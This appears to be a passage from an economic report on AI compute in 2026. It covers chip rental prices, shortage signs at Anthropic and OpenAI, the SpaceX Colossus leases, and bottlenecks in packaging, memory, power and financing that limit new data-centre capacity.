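Users whose work has not changed still save money. The original task still takes 1 million tokens, so it now costs $1, and the chip could complete 400 of them a day. The average cost per task rises only because users have moved on to longer tasks, many of which no model could do before. In an example from Epoch AI, the first AI system capable of a particular job does it for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after, by which time users may be paying $50,000 for a harder one.

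Whether the chip replaces more or less human labour when tasks use more tokens depends on how much work each task achieves. Suppose the chip goes from completing 40 tasks a day to 20, and each old task would take a person one hour. If each new task would take a person eight hours, the chip's daily output rises from 40 hours of human work to 160. If each would take two hours, the output stays at 40 hours. If each would still take one hour, and the extra tokens only make success a little more likely, the output falls to 20 hours.

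Human working time is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Developers had estimated how long each of the repairs tested by Bai and colleagues would take a person. The correlation between those estimates and the tokens agents used was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. An estimate that assumes the same number of tokens for every hour of human work could therefore be badly wrong for a particular job, and its error could change as agents take on different kinds of work. The price series can't correct this because they track the cost of reaching a fixed score, not the cost of replacing an hour of labour.

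## Signs of shortage in deployed systems

By the central estimates, the AI chips in service could do the work of tens of millions of people or more, but a lack of chips may still limit AI today. Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage at the companies with the most popular models, while other owners had spare chips.

### How to recognise a shortage

A company that is short of chips will pay more to rent them, limit how much its customers can use, postpone products or lease from a rival. When demand is weak, rents fall and chips stand idle. Most of these signs can also have other causes:

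| Sign | If chips are scarce | If demand is weak | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a given chip | Rises | Falls | A new model that runs best on that chip |
| Usage caps | Loosen when chips arrive | Loosen without new chips | Flat-price subscriptions, which need caps anyway |
| New products | Companies delay or cancel them | Companies launch them to fill capacity | Safety concerns, poor test results |
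| Leases between rivals | Buyers accept high prices | Owners struggle to find tenants | One company's bad forecast |
| Idle chips | Few | Many | Slow installation, poor scheduling |

The chip market has had a glut before. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes a time when the rent for an H100 had dropped to about $2 an hour. Each chip cost its owner $50,000 or more to set up and run, before electricity and cooling. If the chip lasted five years, the owner needed to earn more than $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market.

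### Rental prices

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GPU rents had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Rents would normally fall, because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The owner of an older chip therefore has to cut its rent by nearly a quarter each year to match the value of a new one.

Rents for the newest chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026) reported in mid-April that Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than 60 days earlier. Soon afterwards, Tunguz put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $4.95, up 114% from $2.31 in early March. If both reports use the same index, the price dipped between mid-February and early March, and the rise from mid-February to $4.95 was about 80%.

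The B200's rental premium over the older H200 also widened, from $0.28 an hour to $1.80. This implies that the H200's hourly price rose 55%, from about $2.03 to $3.15. Tunguz observes that price jumps coincided with major model releases, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needs the larger memory of Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to handle long texts. Some of the B200's price rise may therefore reflect demand for that particular chip, but the H200's rise suggests a wider shortage.

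These prices are for short rentals, but large AI companies get much of their computing through multi-year contracts. For *The Great GPU Shortage*, which covers more of the market, SemiAnalysis surveyed buyers and cloud companies about contracts ranging from on-demand to five years. The firm, which also helps laboratories find chips to rent, compared searching for a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

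By autumn, the size of the increase depended on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median of $3.53 in 36 advertisements. Advertised prices can be too high because they include offers that nobody accepts. The transaction price is well above the $2 charged during the glut but slightly below Latent Space's threshold of $2.85, so an investor would have had little reason to buy a new H100 at the old set-up cost.

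Newer chips were much more expensive to rent. In late November, the B200 was $9.52 an hour and the B300 was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 figure is nearly twice April's, but it is an "implied" price and may not be comparable with the earlier index. The two chips' prices moved in opposite directions that week, so they show no clear change in the market. None of these measures shows rents collapsing as they did in the glut.

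### Usage limits and delayed products

Anthropic's revenue was growing fast when rents jumped, rising from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted its Claude models. It capped how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period, and lowered the caps at busy times.

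On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent a data centre from SpaceX. TechInformed reports that Anthropic also doubled its five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that it raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models through the API, which lets their own software call a model. Anthropic said the new capacity let it raise limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

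Anthropic raised customers' usage limits as soon as it got more chips, which is close to a direct test of whether chips were the binding constraint. The subscription caps are weaker evidence, because subscribers pay a flat price and a company would limit its heaviest users even if it had chips to spare. API customers pay for each token, so Anthropic lost a sale each time it refused a request from them, which a company with idle chips has little reason to do.

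Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as saying the company was making "tough" choices between projects because it lacked compute. CoreWeave raised its rental prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. It could not have imposed these terms if its customers had found plenty of chips elsewhere.

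Tunguz also blames the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for products that OpenAI cancelled. These links are harder to establish, because software faults also cause outages and a company may drop a product because few people use it. Feedbagel counts Anthropic's restricted release of its newest model as another symptom, but developers also restrict models for safety reasons.

### The Colossus lease

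Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from a competitor. xAI had built it to develop the Grok chatbot, and SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026. The site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Two weeks later the companies extended the deal to part of the newer Colossus 2, where Anthropic planned to add GB200 chips throughout June. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

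Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic was paying a large premium. If the lease covered only Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents, $15 billion a year would come to $5.70 an hour for each. To match October's rate of $2.74, the lease would have to cover about 625,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of them in Colossus 2.

The lease is also evidence of spare capacity. askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had turned out not to need all of the two sites' computing power. One laboratory had more chips than it could use while another was rationing its customers' use. Poor forecasting of demand for each company's models can explain this mismatch, but a worldwide ceiling on AI work cannot.

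Anthropic quickly took up the spare capacity. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), put the combined rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, two and a half times the May figure.

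SpaceX's accounts are consistent with a shortage of computing capacity. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly because of computing leases (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion that quarter. If Bloomberg is right and the payments were all for computing, Anthropic supplied about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue.

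### What Anthropic's accounts add

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that its models depend on ever larger amounts of specialised compute. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of that compute, might put their own needs first because they sell competing AI products.

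An amended version a week later gave results for the third quarter:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | +47% |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | +77% |
| Compute expense per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents | +10 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | |

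Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute expense, on short-term capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also treats the short-term purchases as central to the swing to a loss. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid extra for short-term capacity if it already had enough.

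Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. Williams (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be nearing saturation, which could also explain the slowdown. Spending on compute grew faster than revenue, which at first seems to support this.

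However, higher prices account for some of the extra spending. Suppose that short-term capacity cost 50% more than the same chips under a long contract, and that Anthropic bought hardly any of it in the second quarter. The $9.9 billion would then have bought as much compute as $8.2 billion at the long-term price, about 47% more than in the second quarter. Revenue grew by the same percentage. With a smaller premium, capacity would have grown faster than revenue, which would be expected if demand were weakening or research were using more of the chips, so the accounts don't rule out saturation.

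Anthropic's contracts would leave it exposed if demand weakened. It had about $895 billion of commitments of all kinds at the time of the amended filing, and expected to pay $69.8 billion of that within twelve months of the end of September. Its customers can mostly cut their usage with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts customers' contracted future payments at only about $10.8 billion in June.

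The SpaceX leases may give an early sign of any change, because either company can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. But a cancellation would not prove that demand had fallen, because Anthropic already plans to replace costly short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as the latter becomes available.

### Chips that do other work

A laboratory can ration customers' access to its models while using much of its compute for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 research and development took the larger share. Most of that share went to experiments, and a minority went to the final training runs for released models.

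If OpenAI had stopped all research and moved its research chips to inference, it could have roughly doubled the work it did for customers, but it would have fallen behind on its next model. The amount of AI labour available to the public therefore depends partly on how laboratories weigh future models against present sales.

Customers may get an even smaller share of computing at Anthropic. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That would be about 28% of Anthropic's total compute bill for those months, which was about $8.6 billion based on a reported $3 billion for the first quarter and $5.6 billion for the second. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this exceeds the entire compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs. The 28% is uncertain because the company may record the cost of serving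 free users elsewhere.

Based on the chip counts, the five largest AI laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was also in use. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that use its Gemini models. Other cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips for their own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that counting this compute could raise the laboratories' share of the world total by as much as 5 percentage points.

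The leading laboratories cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the world's stock. A limit that one company can now escape by outbidding others would then apply to the whole industry.

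### How many chips are idle

Sherman (2026) claimed in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, an opinion column for the technology site TechRadar, that most privately owned chips do nothing. If that were true, there would be a much larger reserve of computing capacity. However, "idle" can have several meanings, and how idle the same hardware appears can depend heavily on which one is used.

A hypothetical bank owns a server with eight GPUs and has assigned all of them to its data scientists. An inventory of assigned chips would show none idle. If the data scientists run programs on the chips for three hours a day, software that records activity would show the chips idle 87.5% of the time. If the programs reach 20% of the chips' peak speed while running, 97.5% of the server's theoretical capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

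Measured against peak speed, OpenAI's inference chips would be 70% to 95% idle at Epoch AI's figure of 5% to 30% utilisation, even while serving hundreds of millions of people. An idle figure of 95% would therefore be within the range for OpenAI if it referred to peak speed, but would indicate a lot of spare capacity if it meant that chips ran no programs at all.

The number of idle chips at ordinary companies is also limited. The five biggest owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and the other 29% includes cloud companies such as CoreWeave as well as SpaceX. If ordinary companies owned a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, and 95% of those did no work, the idle chips would come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI used. Most would be scattered among small servers on private networks, where their owners cannot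 easily rent them out. The owners could still use them for more of their own work, so a shortage of chips does not limit AI at those companies.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that less than 5% of the GB200 and GB300 chips it tracked were deployed by July 1, 2026. It counted about 100,000 in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million that companies had only announced. Most of the remaining 95% were therefore planned for future sites rather than sitting idle, and many may not have existed yet.

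The index also covers a small part of the market, since its 461,000 deployed Hopper chips are about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. It is more useful for measuring how far announced capacity exceeds existing capacity. OpenAI's contracts in the index total 26 gigawatts, nearly 14 times the 1.9 gigawatts the company had at the end of 2025.

### Many jobs or one hard problem

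Even a company that has to turn customers away can put a great deal of computing into a single task. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can give infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

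The run took 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work, because agents may write much faster than people can think and may also repeat one another's mistakes.

If each of the 10,000 agents did one person's work around the clock, together they would cover the shifts of only 30,000 people, or 0.003% of the world's knowledge workers. On plausible assumptions, they also needed few chips. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, the group would write a million tokens a second. That would take about 2,200 H100-equivalents at the output per chip implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, or about 17,000 at the much lower output calculated for Kimi K2.6 with very long texts. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the run would have used between 0.1% and 1%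 of them. OpenAI's model may need several times as much computing per token, but even then the run would have used a small part of the fleet for less than four days.

The size of the chip stock therefore limits how many people's jobs AI could do at once far more than it limits how much work AI could do on one problem. Work on one problem can matter out of proportion to the hours it takes, because some results are useful to everyone. A proof, a new drug or a flaw in widely used software needs to be found only once, while a million clients need a million contracts drafted.

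Most office work does not benefit in this way, and many problems would remain unsolved even with 10,000 agents. The method suits problems where agents can explore many approaches at once and check the answers reliably. Capacity also becomes scarce again when many groups want to work at this scale. On the assumptions above, a thousand such projects running at once would need between 2.2 million and 17 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and the higher one is more than the world had running at that time.

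## What holds back new capacity

A new chip adds capacity only when it has memory, a server, a building, cooling and electricity. Different industries supply these, and some can expand much faster than others.

### From wafer to working server

AI processors are made many at a time on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. It then packages each processor by mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't make the wiring dense enough, so leading AI chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS. TSMC can add packaging lines faster than it can build a chip factory, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026)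 gives TSMC's expected capacity.

Server makers assemble the chips into racks, and operators install the racks in data centres. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline for build times. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when a site starts operating. It normally assumes 150 days from the completion of the roof, or longer if the site still has no cooling or power equipment by then.

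Data centres get electricity from the grid or from generators on the site. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects waiting times for grid connections. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by an adviser to the International Energy Agency (IEA) about the agency's 2025 AI report, gives equipment lead times from the agency's 2026 report.

| Stage | Lead time | Latest capacity figure | Source |
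|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships | 3.2–3.5 million a year in 2024–25, for all uses | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS packaging | Done about 8 weeks before the chip ships | 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Epoch AI; AsiaAI.FYI |
| HBM | 1–2 years | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | *The IEA Weighs in*; Epoch AI |
| Server installation | Weeks to 3 months | No good world figure | CoreWeave |
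| Building | 12–18 months | Nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025 | Axios |
| Cooling and fitting out | About 5 months of the building time | No good world figure | Epoch AI |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | No good world figure | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Grid connection | 5–7 years in northern Virginia | No good world figure | Qu and colleagues |
| On-site gas turbines | About 5 years | 5.6 gigawatts of on-site power under construction | *The IEA Weighs in* |

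A chip can be in use five to seven months after TSMC starts making it if a powered building is ready. A developer that needs a new grid connection may wait ten times as long.

The lead times can overlap, because a developer can order transformers and apply for a grid connection before construction starts. This lets the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI finds, even though some of their equipment takes longer than that to obtain. Developers that signed contracts for power and equipment early are opening sites quickly, according to Sightline, but newcomers have to wait behind those already in the queue.

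### How the bottleneck moves

Every AI chip needs a processor, packaging, memory and a building with power, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can enter service. Suppose that in one quarter TSMC can make processors for 8 million H100-equivalents and package 6 million, memory makers can supply 5 million, and new buildings can power 7 million. Only 5 million can enter service, and doubling packaging capacity would not change that. Raising memory supply to 9 million would add only 1 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

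Chip packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used almost all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process. TSMC then expanded that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and memory became the scarcest part. US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Samsung had shipped them about 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone, but demand from the four American companies soon absorbed the supply.

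Memory is in short supply partly because each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest supplier of memory for Nvidia's next chips. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Long conversations take up a lot of memory, so the shortage limits AI agents more than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

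Wafers were less of a problem in 2025, because the four companies used only about 12% of the most advanced ones. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. An AI company could therefore get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, whereas almost all HBM and CoWoS capacity already served AI. This is becoming harder as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Apple also uses heavily. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre wafers, the newer 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply by September 2026. Amazon's chip division had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity, but because the process was sold out, this left less for other customers.

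Sources disagree about whether packaging is still a bottleneck. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (July 2026) argues that packaging supply is catching up and that memory is now the limit. In the same month, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity for CoWoS, the company's packaging process, "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Both can be right if customers have reserved all of the packaging capacity but lack the memory to use it fully. Wei also had a commercial reason to emphasise demand for CoWoS, because he was discussing competition from Intel's packaging process.

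TSMC plans to add a lot of packaging capacity, but its plans imply slowing growth. Capacity nearly doubles in 2026, to 130,000 wafers a month. It is rumoured to reach at least 200,000 in 2027, a rise of about 54%, and TSMC plans 260,000 by 2028, another 30%. The computing power added each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If packaging were the limit in 2026, each packaged wafer would have to provide about a third more computing power to sustain that rate. Intel and specialist packaging firms such as Amkor could supply some of the missing capacity.

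In the winter of 2024–25, operators with finished data halls could fill them only as fast as TSMC packaged processors. Around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Memory was limiting the world's production of AI chips at the time, so one company's bottleneck can differ from the industry's.

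The mismatch between chips and data centres could become more common. In October 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warned that AI companies might end up with more chips than working data centres to put them in, in an article summarised by The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026). First-time developers are building almost half of the planned US capacity, which makes the opening dates less reliable.

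### Planned sites and late ones

Much less capacity will open soon than has been announced. In February 2026, Sightline counted 5 gigawatts under construction and due to open that year, less than the nearly 6 gigawatts that had opened in 2025. It still expected 2026 to set a record, but the planned sites where work had not begun could open on time only if construction became much faster.

The gap between proposals and construction is wider for on-site power. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts but are building only 5.6, or 8%. The IEA's satellite tracking of on-site gas projects in the United States shows that about a fifth have started, but that includes sites where workers have only cleared the land. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, which is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology.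 It seems unlikely that all of them could be built soon. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term.

Even the figures for operating capacity are uncertain. In 2025, companies bought AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 13 million H100s. If all these chips were as efficient as the GB200, their servers would need about 11 gigawatts, nearly twice the capacity Sightline counted as opening that year. Sightline may have missed smaller sites, and many chips probably went into existing buildings or had not yet been installed.

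Many sites under construction are late. SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found that about 40% of US AI data centres due in 2026 were at risk of delay. *Analytics group signals possible delays*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny this. Satellite images can show that a building has no roof or cooling equipment, but not how far work inside has progressed, so the estimate is more reliable for sites at an early stage than for those close to opening.

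A three-month delay matters less than it might seem when capacity is growing quickly. If planned capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and every site opens three months late, running capacity on any given date will be about 20% below plan. If only 40% of sites are late and they are of average size, the shortfall is about 8%. Longer delays and cancellations would increase the shortfall.

Shortages of equipment and workers are among the constraints on new capacity. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reports that a lack of skilled workers could slow construction despite billions of dollars in funding. By October, projects were also short of gas turbines and grid capacity. More money can ease labour shortages if it attracts workers from other projects, but training new electricians takes time.

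Permits and local opposition are harder to predict. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review, and local permitting delays left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. In New Mexico, the developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter had chosen a site, but state regulators blocked the pipeline that would have supplied it with gas. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which limits a company's legal liability when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract.

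Residents commonly object to higher electricity prices, which many blame on data centres. The IEA finds that new demand can raise prices where supply is tight, but that a data centre can lower them where the grid has spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs across more customers. A developer that pays for the grid upgrades it needs may therefore face less opposition, although this does not address complaints about jobs, water or the environment.

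### Enough electricity, too few connections

The world is not close to running out of electricity for AI. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That was 1.7% of world consumption, which the agency puts at 28,200 terawatt-hours in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load for a year would take about 260 terawatt-hours, or 0.9% of world consumption.

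The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple. Data centres would account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity use from 2025 to 2030, with the rest going to uses including industry, transport and cooling.

Data centres can use a much larger share of electricity in a single country than they do worldwide. Quartz (2026) reports a projection by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, that data centres could use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2023. The range is wide because the share depends on efficiency gains, the uptake of AI and how many planned sites companies build.

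The more immediate problem is getting power to a particular site when the site needs it. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts, and existing customers usually draw 600 but reach 950 on the coldest evenings. The grid operator can't promise a new data centre 300 megawatts at all times, even though the line usually has 400 to spare. If the data centre agrees to draw no more than 50 megawatts on those evenings, by using batteries or generators or by pausing work, it can connect without a new line. The IEA recommends that grid operators consider offering faster connections to customers who accept such limits.

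New transmission lines and power stations take far longer to complete than data centres. Qu and colleagues estimate that permitting and building a transmission line takes four to eight years, compared with one to two for a large data centre. US power stations that came online in 2025 had waited a median of five years after requesting a grid connection, according to Berkeley Lab research reported by Fortune (2026), while companies typically want a gigawatt within two years. A data centre may depend on a new power station that has to go through this queue.

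On-site gas generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it needs turbines. Orders for turbines rose 70% in 2025, and new ones take five years to arrive, so a developer who has not already ordered them may get power no sooner than from the grid. Developers also have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines can fail and AI servers' power use can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, well below the 70 gigawatts of on-site power that developers have proposed.

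Companies can also build data centres where power is available and send the work there. Sending data over a network takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. A million tokens of text take up roughly 4 megabytes, so transmitting them uses about a quarter of a watt-hour. Qu and colleagues modelled where companies could put new data centres, accounting for electricity grids, gas, water, fibre networks, land and financial risk. If companies kept building in the usual places, 10% to 15% of data centres would still be waiting for connections in 2030. Moving them to places with spare power, such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online.

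This supports the view that the shortage is mainly of connections, but the model probably understates how hard it is to relocate. Google's experience in Finland shows that opposition can arise in the preferred regions too. Governments may restrict where companies can send advanced chips or private data, and skilled builders are harder to find in some places than others.

The cooling and power demands of AI servers make it harder to add capacity by reusing old buildings. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. One rack could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. An existing data centre may have a grid connection large enough for new chips but lack the liquid cooling, electrical equipment or floor strength to use them.

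### Whether the money will last

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest technology companies supply most of it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their combined spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of the country's economic output, twice its earlier share.

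Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle is growing much faster than their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. On these trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, whereas Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

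A company can keep building after it crosses that point. All five are profitable and can use savings, borrow or sell shares. They are also committing to more leases. PIMCO, an investment firm, counts $822 billion of future lease payments that the big cloud companies have not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February. But growth will increasingly depend on lenders and investors, who can change their minds faster than a company can finish a data centre.

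Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading laboratories. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure while its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 lenders had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

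In the largest of these deals, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have this guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with partial guarantees from Google.

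Some investors are willing to lend against Anthropic's future revenue without a guarantee, but their loans cover only about an eighth of the TPU deal. Broadcom and its partners want the same arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, that would take roughly $700 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees. Broadcom's exposure falls as customers pay their rent, but there may still not be enough suppliers with the financial strength to guarantee that much.

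Smaller companies may run short of money sooner. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and have far less income from other businesses than Google or Microsoft, so they rely more on borrowing. A capital shortage there is compatible with Epoch AI's finding about Anthropic, because Anthropic's suppliers can guarantee its debts.

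Analysts expect the big technology companies' capital spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Epoch AI estimates that capacity typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so $1.1 trillion would pay for 25 gigawatts a year if all of it went to AI. If neither spending nor the cost per gigawatt changed, each year would add the same number of gigawatts, and growth in computing power would depend on better chips. But analysts have recently been much too cautious. They raised their forecast for 2026 from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so the predicted plateau is weak evidence that spending will stop growing.

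### Training one model or deploying AI widely

These shortages suggest that AI capacity will grow more slowly before 2030. The IEA considers its faster near-term growth scenarios less likely because of bottlenecks throughout the supply chain, but it thinks growth could be faster after 2030 as new factories open. AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a bottleneck until at least 2028.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues find that the compute used to train each leading model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. But they say it is an open question whether chip production, energy and investment can keep pace, and they warn that companies may cut spending sharply if AI doesn't earn enough.

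Training a single model takes much less capacity than widespread use of AI. A study by Epoch AI found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as large as the biggest known run, for Grok 4. Over 100 days, with chips working at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, it would take about 35 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as were running in September 2026. If the stock of chips keeps growing, the run would need only a fraction of those available in 2030.

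At the earlier estimate of 15 workers per inference chip, matching the work of all 1 billion knowledge workers would take about 67 million H100-equivalents, or more than 130 million if only half of the world's chips did inference. This is nearly four times as many as the training run needs, and the chips would have to run all year instead of for 100 days. The estimate of 15 is very uncertain, but the comparison shows how training could keep growing while a shortage of chips still held back deployment.

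Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Even $10 billion is little more than 1% of the big technology companies' capital spending in 2026. A laboratory could therefore pay for a much larger training run without any growth in total spending, as long as some chips were moved from other uses.

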